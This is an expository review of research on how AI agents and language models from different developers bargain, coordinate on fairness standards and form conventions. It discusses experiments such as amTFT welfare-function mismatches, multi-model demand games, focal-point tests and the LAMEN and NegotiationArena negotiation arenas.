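The bias can also delay agreement. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the two parties' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased.

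Like the students in the 28% group, a language model usually learns its role, from its instructions, before it sees anything else. But if models have this bias, two copies of the same model would both have it. Like private information, it could therefore cause impasses without causing a mismatch penalty.

### Agents trained to follow different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested the pairing that Roth and Schoumaker left out, using artificial agents that cannot talk and that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each agent has a policy, a learned rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. The agents played four games.

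| Game | Rules | Evident way to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent cooperates or defects in every round | Yes |
| Coin Game | Agents move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin earns 1, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour | Yes |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Agents who choose the same action get 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, depending on the action. Otherwise both get 0 | No |
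| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Both agents must step on a shared coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the other coin | No |

In the last game, the total reward is highest if the agents always take the shared coin. Under a rule based on both total reward and equality, the agent that gains less from the shared coin can occasionally take a coin of its own.

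The learning algorithm LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) adjusts an agent's policy while taking into account how the change will affect what its opponent learns next. Unlike LOLA, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat) needs a standard of fairness, which it gets from a welfare function that scores outcomes. It trains a cooperative policy for both players that maximizes this score, and a punishment policy that minimizes the opponent's reward. During play, the agent compares its opponent's actions with what the cooperative policy would have done. If the opponent has gained too much by departing from that policy, the agent punishes it for a while and then returns to cooperation.

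Stastny and colleagues trained amTFT with two welfare functions. The utilitarian one adds up the two agents' values, V₁ + V₂. The inequity-averse one subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards:

w = V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁ − e₂|

Here e₁ and e₂ are running totals of the two agents' recent rewards, E is the average over possible courses of play, and β sets how much inequality matters.

After training, the researchers paired each agent with its training partner and with independently trained agents, some with the same welfare function and some with a different one. LOLA has no stated welfare function, so the researchers classified its policies by their outcomes in self-play.

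To avoid favouring either welfare function, they scored each pair by both. Each score is the pair's improvement over complete failure divided by the largest possible improvement, and the pair's final score is the higher of the two. A pair that does perfectly by either welfare function therefore gets 1, and a pair that fails to cooperate gets about 0.

In the two games with an obvious way to cooperate, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they lost a little when they shared a welfare function and a lot when they did not. Independently trained amTFT pairs scored as follows in the bargaining Coin Game.

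| First agent's standard | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two utilitarian agents score 0.82, and two inequity-averse agents score 0.95. When a utilitarian agent plays first and an inequity-averse agent second, the score falls to 0.12, but it is 0.92 when the roles are reversed. As the theory section predicted, different fairness standards cause trouble in only one role order. This would make sense if the first agent gains more from the shared coin. An inequity-averse second agent would then take extra coins as compensation, and its utilitarian partner would treat this as cheating and punish it. With the roles reversed, the inequity-averse agent would tolerate some extra coins, but the utilitarian agent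 never takes them.

Applying the mismatch formula to these scores gives ½(0.82 + 0.95) − ½(0.12 + 0.92) = 0.365.

In Bach or Stravinsky, one agent keeps choosing the action that leads to payoffs of 4 and 1 while the other keeps choosing the action that leads to 2 and 2, so the clash does not depend on roles. Neither treats the other's choice as cheating, but neither can respond to it, so both keep getting nothing. LOLA agents had the same problem, as separate training runs settled on different outcomes although nobody had given them different goals.

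Some of the researchers' choices sharpened the contrast. They discarded utilitarian training runs in Bach or Stravinsky that had reached the 2 and 2 outcome. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and those labelled utilitarian differed only slightly. LOLA pairs with different labels did only slightly worse than pairs with the same label, so the large loss in that game comes from amTFT, whose standards the researchers had set far apart.

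### Agents that can change their standard

Stastny and colleagues' proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, one that can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version gives amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, at random or by preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the opponent behaves differently, the agent first checks whether this behaviour fits another welfare function.
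3. If it does, the agent picks again from its own set.
4. If it does not, the agent treats the behaviour as cheating and punishes it.

An agent that checks whether its partner is following a different standard before punishing it avoids the mistake that led to the 0.12 score. That score rises to 0.91 if the first agent accepts both standards, and to 0.69 if only the second does. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of welfare functions did not overlap. Finding the shared function can take time. If two agents each choose at random between two standards, they have an even chance of matching on each try, so one pair in eight would still be mismatched after three tries.

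The drawback is that a flexible agent ends up following whatever standard a rigid counterpart insists on. Suppose two developers are choosing agents for Bach or Stravinsky, and two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either outcome. Leaving out the rounds they spend searching, the average payoffs to the first and second agent are:

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent insists on 2 and 2 |
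|---|---|---|
| **First agent flexible** | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| **First agent insists on 4 and 1** | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each developer does better by sending a rigid agent if the other sends a flexible one, and a flexible agent if the other sends a rigid one. The developers therefore face the same kind of bargaining problem as their agents, and if both send rigid agents, neither gets anything.

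Stastny and colleagues also show that if an agent's counterpart follows a norm that is an equilibrium, the agent can do no better by sticking to a different norm than by giving in, because following the counterpart's norm is by definition the best reply. The rigid agent may do much worse if each agent mistakes the other's norm for a violation and punishes it indefinitely.

### How far this carries over to language models

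The 0.12 score shows how much two agents can lose if their developers give them different standards and the agents cannot discuss those standards. It is not evidence that language model developers actually set different standards. The LOLA result in Bach or Stravinsky gives more reason for concern, because separate training was enough to produce incompatible behaviour there.

Language models have a better starting point than these agents had because they share a background of human writing, but the people who wrote it recognize more than one standard of fairness. Roth and Murnighan's players came from a common culture and could send each other messages, yet between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree. A model trained on such people's writing can probably argue for either equal shares or equal gains, depending on which suits its role.

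If so, models from two developers would resemble agents with overlapping sets of welfare functions. Their separate training would affect which standard each tries first and how readily it concedes. Mixed pairs would then be more likely to lose time, or to agree on terms that favour the model that concedes less readily, than to fail almost completely as the 0.12 pair did.

Talking should also help. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could deliberate together about which principles should decide the outcome, and language models can already attempt this in ordinary conversation. However, a bargainer may discuss only the principles that favour its own side, as shown by the $20 players who kept quiet about their prizes.

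Information may matter as much as any difference in training. Stastny and colleagues' agents knew each other's rewards exactly. A company's purchasing agent usually does not know what a deal is worth to the seller, or how much the seller knows about the company. The purchasing agent's situation is closer to Roth and Murnighan's private conditions, which included their highest failure rates, than to an experiment that gives both models the full table of payoffs.

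## Simultaneous demands and coordination without discussion

The most direct test for a clash of standards is to have models from different developers play the demand game and count how often their demands exceed the total. Affonso ran much of that experiment in April 2026, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games in 51,906 trials. Three of the games involve bargaining:

- The Nash demand game over 100 tokens, which a pair plays for ten rounds, seeing all earlier demands and payoffs.
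- Alternating offers over at most five rounds, with a total that shrinks after each refusal.
- A negotiation over three issues, each worth a different amount to each side.

Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, played each other and copies of themselves, with five trials planned for every pairing in every game. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only scripted opponents, so the experiment produced no data on how the strongest models bargain with each other.

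### How much the models demand

In the demand game, Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the tokens on average. OpenAI's newest models demanded more, though Affonso doesn't say how much. Among the models that played each other, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

Two models that always demanded what Anthropic's models demand on average would claim between 64 and 82 of the 100 tokens, leaving 18 to 36 unclaimed. Two models in the middle of the wider range would leave 17 unclaimed. Only a pair with both models at the very top of that range would demand too much, with a total of 102. On these averages, demanding too little wastes more tokens than demanding too much.

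However, asking for too little does not produce a mismatch penalty as long as no pair's demands add up to more than 100. A model that asks for too little lowers a pair's combined payoff by the same amount whichever model it plays with, like the weaker bargainer in the first section's example.

Average demands also don't show the variation that causes clashes. Two models that always demand 40 tokens earn 80 per round between them. If each demands 20 half the time and 60 half the time, the average demand is still 40, but a quarter of the rounds end with demands totaling 120 and no payoff, so the pair earns an average of only 50 tokens per round. A low average can also result from a clash. If both models demand 60 in round one, get nothing, and then demand 38 in the other nine rounds, each model's average demand is about 40.

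The Anthropic figures have a further problem because four of the company's six models played only against scripts. A model that has watched its opponent demand 60 for several rounds does best by demanding 40, whatever it considers fair. Its average demand then reflects the script as well as its own view of what is fair.

For all three bargaining games, Affonso reports only the average share a model demanded and how much its demands varied within a trial. Affonso does not report how often demands exceeded 100, how many tokens went unclaimed, whether the alternating offers ended in a deal and in which round, or how self-play compared with cross-play for any developer's models. In the three-issue game, two models could each ask for half of every issue without making incompatible demands, yet miss the gains from giving each issue to the side that values it more. The public dataset includes the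 choices from every round, so others could calculate the missing rates for the sixteen models that played each other.

### Why cooperative models do not demand less

The study's main result is that models differ widely in how often they cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma and nine other games where private gain conflicts with the common good, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Opus played only against scripts, but the gap was nearly as wide among the models that played each other, where Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate at 56.8%. These models' demands in bargaining did not follow their cooperation rates.

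Two models with opposite attitudes to cooperation can make compatible demands in the demand game. A selfish player who expects the other to demand 50 should also demand 50, as should a player who believes in equal shares. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so a selfish model and a generous one should behave differently.

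Mixing the same two models could still lower total scores in other games. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Suppose one idealized model cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, and another always defects. Over ten rounds, two copies of the first earn 60 points in total and two copies of the second earn 20. A mixed pair earns 5 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, or 23 in total. The mismatch penalty is 17 points, the difference between the same-model average of 40 and the mixed pair's 23. The real models are less extreme, but Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5.1% after its opponent defected, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in either case.

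The paper's only comparison of self-play and cross-play also concerns cooperation. Most of the sixteen models cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or less. This result fits the example, but it cannot show whether any model lost tokens in bargaining.

A result for one pair of models, such as GPT and Gemini, may not hold for the next version of either. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Over three generations of Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. OpenAI's model was therefore the more cooperative of the oldest pair, and Google's was the more cooperative of the newest. Affonso doesn't report how bargaining demands changed across versions, so these may have been steadier.

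The developer's name can also be a poor guide to how alike two models are. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, although Affonso calls the developer's name the best predictor of cooperation. Affonso also compared the words the models used to explain their choices. The average distance in wording between models from different developers was 1.33 times that between models from the same developer. Without Anthropic's models, the ratio fell to 1.0. Anthropic's models resemble one another, but two OpenAI models may differ as much as an OpenAI model and a Google model do.

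### Whether different models find the same focal point

If models can't talk, their demands will match only if the same division stands out to both. Aharon and colleagues tested this kind of coordination without any conflict of interest, using 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as a choice among five times of the week or five prizes. Depending on the instructions, the player picks any option, guesses what a partner will choose, or tries to choose the same option as the partner.

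The researchers measured success with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If m_j of n players choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1)

They then multiplied it by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The main results cover seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. Here are the average scores when the players were trying to match.

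| | Humans | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

These scores pool answers only within a family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, coordination was substantially worse, and people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions. The drop probably understates how hard it is to coordinate across developers, because about 35% of random pairs in the full pool still come from the same family if all seven models contribute equally. The researchers do not report a score for each pair of models, so we cannot tell which families coordinate badly with each other.

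Their examples show where models and people choose differently. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people guessing a partner's choice picked 2000, but many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing, people trying to match mostly chose money and scored 4.33, which means about 87% of random pairs agreed. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or about 54%. On a question about places in North America, models tended to take the first option listed, which fails when two players see the list in different orders.

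More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B sometimes wrote a long analysis and still settled on the first option. With high reasoning and a prompt to think about local culture, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham's football club won the league that year. A shared hint was more useful. When the models were told that they and their partner were from Nottingham, the score on the times-of-the-week question rose to 4.74 out of 5, and nearly every answer was Saturday night. Two companies could likewise make their agents more compatible by giving both the same instruction about which division to expect, if they can agree on one beforehand.

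An even split of cash is easier than most of these questions because it is the midpoint of the range, and models leaned towards central options on the Nottingham questions. The chocolate and prime number questions are more like choosing between equal tokens and equal money, where several answers have a reason behind them and each model has to guess which reason the other will find most obvious.

### Claiming discs without talking

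One game in the same paper, the Bargaining Table, does involve a division. Two players each have a square on a 9-by-9 board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value. Otherwise, both players lose 20% of that value.

Aharon and colleagues combined models' choices with those 93 students had made in an earlier experiment. They also report results for two scripts, one that gives each disc to the nearest player and a greedy one that claims every disc for itself. The table shows joint payoffs over ten boards, with two figures where the researchers tried both seats. When two greedy scripts meet, they contest every disc and lose 20.8 points each, so the discs must be worth 104 in total.

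| Players | Joint payoff | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 51.5 | 49% |
| GPT-oss model and a human | 60.8 and 61.3 | 58% and 59% |
| Nearest-player script and a human | 65.6 and 75.7 | 63% and 73% |
| Greedy script and a human | 26.4 and 29.6 | 25% and 28% |
| Two greedy scripts | −41.6 | −40% |

Pairs of one human and one model did better than pairs of two humans, but they still lost a lot of value. A pair loses the full value of a contested disc plus a fine of 40%, so the figures imply that the human and the model disagreed over discs worth about 30% of the total, compared with about 36% for two humans.

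With the greedy script, pairs that differ in toughness score higher than matched pairs, as the theory section predicted. A greedy player does badly with a human but far worse with another greedy player. The two matched pairs, human with human and script with script, average 4.9 points, and the mixed pairs average 28.0, so the mismatch penalty is −23.

The researchers did not pair models with each other in this game, but they found that, with no special instructions, Llama and Qwen models kept slightly more for themselves than GPT-oss models did. This small difference in toughness might cause a few contested discs, but a much smaller loss than between two greedy scripts. Players can also coordinate using a rule that everybody can see from the board, which is to give each disc to whoever is nearest. Two companies negotiating a contract may have no such rule.

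### Whether post-training gives developers a common standard

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then adjust it towards responses that people approve of. This second stage, post-training, could give models from different developers a common standard if the people judging the responses have similar ideas of fairness. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models from 23 families with their post-trained versions by measuring how well each model's probabilities predicted choices that people had made in games. The models did not play the games themselves.

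On one-shot games with two actions per player, post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons. Their predictions also correlated more strongly with equilibrium play, at 0.41 on average compared with 0.28 for base models. In multi-round games, base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, apparently because post-trained models predicted too little retaliation and bluffing. The exception was the first round. In alternating-offers bargaining, post-trained models predicted better in 61 of 93 comparisons in round one, but in 4 of 86 from round two onwards.

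Post-training moved models from many developers in a similar direction, towards what Shapira and colleagues call normative behaviour. This is only weak support for a common standard. Being closer to equilibrium does not settle how to divide 100 tokens, because every exact division is an equilibrium. A model's prediction of what a person will do may also differ from what the model would do itself, and the study covers only open-weight models.

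Post-training also makes a model's responses less varied, which could help or hurt. Shapira and colleagues point to a formula for the policy that a standard form of post-training aims at:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability of response x, r(x) is the reward for that response, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the base model. Suppose the base model is equally likely to apply the equal-tokens and the equal-money standard. If a modest preference among the raters gives one standard 1 more unit of reward and β is 0.25, the new model will choose that standard about 98% of the time, because the odds are exp(1/0.25), or about 55 to 1.

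In the theory section's token game, two models that pick between the standards at random do as well with each other as with their own copies. If post-training pushes both models towards the same standard, every pair does better. If it pushes them towards different standards, each model does better with its own copy but worse with the other model. So the less each model varies its choice, the more it matters whether developers reward the same division, which Shapira and colleagues did not measure.

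The evidence that models differ in which offers they accept is more direct. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, showed twelve open-weight models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100. In one version, a model that rejected an offer received 40 points anyway, so it should have refused anything lower. Only the one model trained for reasoning put its threshold there. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never showed a clear threshold. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger models may be more alike. But among models like these, a proposer that assumes its counterpart shares its threshold could easily make an offer the counterpart will refuse.

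Models may also treat a copy differently because they expect it to think as they do. Za, Panos and Čuhel (*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*) examined more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy. The partner's identity mattered only through what the models inferred about its behaviour. If this extends to bargaining, models from different developers could gain some of the advantage of self-play when they have reason to expect each other to reason similarly.

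### Conventions formed by repeated play

Models that start with different expectations might still converge if they meet often enough, as Young's players do. Researchers have studied this mostly with the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to agree on a name for something. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) used it to study how language models reach shared conventions through pairwise encounters alone. Agents in the naming-game experiments described here do not have to divide anything.

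Some of the agreement among copies of one model comes more from preferences they already share than from interaction. In Bin Tareaf's version, 24 agents chose from the same ten names, remembered their last five encounters, and settled on a convention largely because they already favored the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached a convention but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached one reliably. A self-play experiment on bargaining could have the same weakness if both copies see the possible divisions in the same order.

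Fewer studies mix different models in one population. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put eight agents from each of three models into a group of 24 and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. At each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The agents had no reward and no instruction to agree. In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's label took over most often.

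To explain this, the researchers gave each model a strength w, which measures how far it exaggerates the majority in its memory. An agent whose memory is 60% one label might use that label 80% of the time. In their equation, when only two labels are in use, with shares x₁ and x₂, the first spreads if w₁x₁ > w₂x₂. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the largest has a fitted strength of 3.44 and the smallest 2.52. In a population of those two, the larger model's label should therefore spread whenever its share is above 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or about 42%. Chance can still reverse the outcome, and in the three-model Gemma groups the largest model's label won 78% of the time.

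One of the tests combined three models of similar size from different developers, Gemma 4 31B from Google and two Qwen models from Alibaba. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time. These shares add up to 100%, so the mixed groups apparently always reached a convention, and no model clearly dominated. This is mildly encouraging for mixed pairs, though one combination is limited evidence. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses behaviour extracted from four models and rewards pairs for saying the same word, but there too an agent scores the same whichever word prevails.

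Dividing tokens differs from choosing a meaningless label because the agents care which convention wins. Moving from 50/50 to 75/25 takes 25 tokens from player B, and an agent that readily gives up a label may resist that. If the influence of stronger models did carry over to divisions, the agents would probably agree on the stronger model's terms. The other side would get a worse deal, but no value would be wasted.

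The closest existing test is the ten-round demand game in Affonso's experiment, where pairs of models from different developers could see every earlier demand. If two models each demand 125 tokens in round one and 100 by round five, they have formed a convention and the clash was temporary. If they are still demanding 125 in round ten, repetition has not helped. Distinguishing these cases requires the demands from each round, not just an average over all ten.

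## The first negotiation arenas, 2023 to 2024

Two models that can talk may be able to fix a mismatch before it harms either of them. Around the start of 2024, two research teams studied such conversations by building arenas, fixed sets of negotiation games in which any model can play any other. Developers have since replaced all the models involved, so the scores don't describe current models. The arenas are still useful because they show how a missed instruction or a misread rule can look like an impasse.

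### Negotiating a lease with private payoffs

Davidson and colleagues had one model act for a landlord and another for a tenant. In the simplest game, they negotiate only the monthly rent, from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100. The landlord's payoff rises from 0 points at $500 to 10 points at $1,500, and the tenant's falls from 10 points to 0 over the same range. Neither model sees the other's payoff table.

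In each turn, an agent writes a private "mental note" listing an offer it would accept on every issue, then sends a message. The negotiation ends when both agents write "We agree on all issues", or after ten rounds. If any issue is still open, both get zero.

The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the issues:

- Rent is a distributive issue, because every point one side gains is a point the other loses.
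- The length of the lease is a compatible issue. Both tables give more points for a longer lease, so the agents only have to discover that they want the same thing.
- A game with two issues is integrative if each side cares more about a different one, which lets them trade concessions.

The researchers recorded a soft agreement if the two agents' notes listed the same acceptable offers, even if neither agent declared a deal. They recorded a hard agreement if both agents also wrote the agreed phrase. If both wrote the phrase but their notes differed, they recorded no agreement.

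Five models took part in both self-play and cross-play. The table gives their agreement rates over all games and their soft agreement rates in the game with a single distributive issue.

| Model | Soft, self-play | Soft, cross-play | Hard, self-play | Hard, cross-play | One distributive issue, self-play | One distributive issue, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat-bison (Google) | 19% | 43% | 10% | 18% | 35% | 49% |
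| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 61% | 50% | 26% | 21% | 88% | 55% |
| Command (Cohere) | 36% | 46% | 18% | 20% | 10% | 52% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 28% | 42% | 19% | 25% | 75% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 46% | 48% | 40% | 34% | 53% | 57% |
| Mean | 38% | 46% | 23% | 24% | 52% | 54% |

Models seem to reach soft agreement more readily with other models than with copies of themselves, as the mean rate rises from 38% in self-play to 46% in cross-play. But the rate of hard agreement and the rate on a single distributive issue barely change.

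Part of the rise probably comes from the mix of games. GPT-4's self-play rate is 42% if the six kinds of game are weighted equally, but its published average is 28%, so the harder games seem to have had more weight. With equal weights, the five models average about 43% in self-play and 46% in cross-play.

Claude 2 went against the trend. On the single distributive issue, it agreed with its own copy 88% of the time but with other models only 55% of the time. If each model contributed a fixed amount to a pair's agreement rate, like the weaker bargainer in the first section's example, Claude 2's less reliable partners would account for most of this drop, bringing its rate down to 66%. The other 11 points are a mismatch penalty, averaged over four partners. Command agreed with its own copy only 10% of the time but with other models 52% of the time, which is 16 points more than fixed contributions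 would predict.

Agreement rates also don't measure how good the deals were. When two copies of GPT-4 negotiated a compatible issue, where both sides wanted the same outcome, they agreed only 58% of the time, but their deals earned 99% of the available points. Two copies of Claude 2 agreed 75% of the time and earned 61% of the points in their deals, apparently because they often compromised when they didn't need to. With failed negotiations counted as zero, GPT-4 averaged 57% of the points and Claude 2 averaged 46%. GPT-4's average dropped to 43% when it negotiated with other models, even though neither side could gain by holding out.

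### Penalties for particular pairs

These averages combine the OpenAI pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the cross-family pairs. The paper's appendix allows the two to be separated for the competitive games, which have one or two distributive issues and no chance to trade concessions. Every deal in these games divides the same total, so a lower agreement rate also means less surplus.

| Pair | Average of the two self-play rates | Rate with each other | Mismatch penalty (points) |
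|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 and chat-bison | 49% | 34% | 15 |
| Claude 2 and GPT-4 | 65% | 56% | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (same developer) | 52% | 44% | 8 |
| Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 | 61% | 60% | 1 |
| Command and GPT-3.5 | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| chat-bison and GPT-4 | 39% | 40% | −1 |
| Claude 2 and Command | 50% | 56% | −6 |
| chat-bison and Command | 24% | 37% | −13 |
| chat-bison and GPT-3.5 | 36% | 50% | −14 |
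| Command and GPT-4 | 40% | 61% | −21 |

The nine cross-family pairs have an average penalty of about −3.5 points, so they agreed slightly more often than the matched pairs. The pair of OpenAI models has a penalty of 8 points. If a difference in developer had been the main obstacle to agreement, the cross-family pairs should have had the higher penalty.

The comparison relies on only one same-developer pair, though, and the estimates are noisy. The *LAMEN Negotiation Transcripts* (2023), the public release of all the negotiations, contains 942 self-play and 1,984 cross-play conversations. If these are spread evenly, each mixed pair played about 66 competitive games and each model played about 52 with a copy of itself. The penalties then have a standard error of roughly 8 points, and somewhat more for GPT-4, which played fewer games because it was expensive. Only the figure for Command and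 GPT-4 is more than two standard errors from zero, and one such result among ten pairs could easily occur by chance.

### Failures that have nothing to do with terms

Many failed negotiations in this arena may not have involved a real dispute. When GPT-4 could not see how many rounds were left, it often came close to a deal and then kept haggling. One agent might offer $900 and the other $1,000, and they would then make gradually closer offers, such as $925 and $942, until time ran out. Showing the round number raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost 50%, so the main experiments included it, though it made little difference to GPT-3.5.

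To record a deal, the agents also had to follow rules on wording and format. More than half of Claude 2's soft agreements in self-play were not hard agreements because at least one agent never wrote the closing phrase. The agents also had to record offers in their notes in a fixed data format. If an agent got the format wrong, GPT-3.5 tried to extract the offer, and a misreading could make two matching notes look different. The five models used the right format at least 92% of the time in self-play, so formatting errors can explain only some of the failures.

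Lack of information was probably not the main obstacle to agreement either. In a smaller test by Davidson and colleagues, copies of GPT-3.5 reached agreement 42.5% of the time when they could see each other's payoffs and 40% of the time when they couldn't. Real bargainers would normally benefit more from learning exactly what the other side wants.

If much of the trouble was procedural, a more capable partner might have helped a weaker model finish. Davidson and colleagues suggest that strong models could act as teachers, and EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team worked, says in its summary that models seemed to copy each other's behaviour. The evidence is that in cross-play, the models that were worst at following instructions improved and the best got worse. Claude 2, for example, kept within the message word limit 9% of the time in self-play and 41% in cross-play.

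The same pattern would appear even if no model changed its behaviour, provided each cross-play figure averages the two agents in a negotiation. The third column below shows the average expected in that case, calculated from the self-play figures.

| Model | Within the message limit, self-play | Average with partners if nobody changed | Cross-play figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-bison | 99% | 78% | 76% |
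| Claude 2 | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Command | 42% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 70% | 72% |

All five predictions are within three points of the published figures. The paper presents the figures as each model's own scores, but the close match makes it doubtful that partners taught each other anything. The released transcripts show which agent wrote each message, so they could settle the question.

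A weak model can benefit from a strong partner without learning from it. Suppose a negotiation succeeds if at least one agent steers it to a clear offer, which a strong model does 80% of the time and a weak one 20%. Two strong copies then agree in 96% of negotiations and two weak copies in 36%, an average of 66%. A mixed pair agrees in 84%, so the mismatch penalty is −18 points. In the first section's example of invalid acceptances, both agents had to act correctly, and incompetence produced a positive penalty. Errors can therefore raise or lower the penalty, depending on whether one competent agent is enough to reach agreement.

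Higher agreement in cross-play is therefore weak evidence that the models shared a standard of fairness. The competitive games also could not have shown a conflict between equal shares and equal gains, because a rent of $1,000 gives both sides 5 points.

### NegotiationArena

The second project let models from OpenAI and Anthropic bargain over money and goods. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena and used it to compare GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Each model played every other model 60 times in each role in three games:

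- In the resource exchange, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other has the reverse, and each tries to maximize its total.
- In the multi-turn ultimatum game, player 1 has $100 and the two must agree on a split, with up to eight turns of offers and counteroffers. If they fail, both get nothing.
- In the buyer-seller game, an object costs the seller 40 to produce and is worth 60 to the buyer. Each knows only its own figure.

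*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) later adapted these games for newer models.

The main measure was the win rate, the share of games, excluding ties, in which a player ended up with more than its opponent. A tie could mean either an equal split or no deal. In the ultimatum game, Claude 2 had a 97% win rate as player 1 against GPT-3.5, but kept only $49.70 on average. Against Claude 2.1, its win rate was almost the same, at 98%, but it kept an average of $70.60, over $20 more.

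Bianchi and colleagues do not tabulate how often each pair failed to agree, but their confidence intervals put a ceiling on it. Let μ be player 1's average payoff and σ the standard deviation. Since player 1 gets zero whenever the players fail to agree, the share of failures can be at most

σ² / (σ² + μ²)

A game that ended without a deal paid nothing, so even a few of them among payoffs of around $60 would spread the results widely. When Claude 2.1 played first against GPT-4, it averaged $61.20, with an interval of ±$2.90. Over 60 games, this implies a standard deviation of about $11.50, so at most 3% of the games can have ended without a deal. If one game in ten had failed, the standard deviation would have been at least $20.

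The table gives player 1's average payoff and, in brackets, the highest possible rate of failure.

| Player 1 | GPT-4 as player 2 | Claude 2.1 as player 2 | Claude 2 as player 2 | GPT-3.5 as player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60.30 (4%) | $60.40 (3%) | $49.70 (21%) |
| Claude 2.1 | $61.20 (3%) | – | $67.80 (8%) | $61.30 (21%) |
| Claude 2 | $58.10 (3%) | $70.60 (8%) | – | $49.70 (34%) |
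| GPT-3.5 | $54.50 (18%) | $60.00 (18%) | $59.20 (9%) | – |

GPT-4 and the two Claude models almost always reached a deal with each other. Their mixed games realized at least 96% of the $100 on average. The experiment did not include the self-play games needed to calculate the mismatch penalty exactly, but the penalty for these pairs was at most about $4, because two copies of one model cannot realize more than the full $100. With only 60 games per cell, however, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in ten.

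The pairings with a high ceiling on draws that paid both players nothing all include GPT-3.5, whether its partner came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Bianchi and colleagues attribute player 1's lower earnings against GPT models to a greater number of these draws. That may well be true of GPT-3.5, but when a Claude model played first against GPT-4, at most two games in 60 can have ended that way, so most of the draws must have been equal splits.

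### Different opening offers, similar agreement

In these negotiations, first offers from both Claude models clustered around $10 and $50, while those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were mostly near $50. In an earlier version of the paper, Bianchi and colleagues put the average difference at $10. The similarity between the two Claude models is an early sign of a bargaining style shared within a model family.

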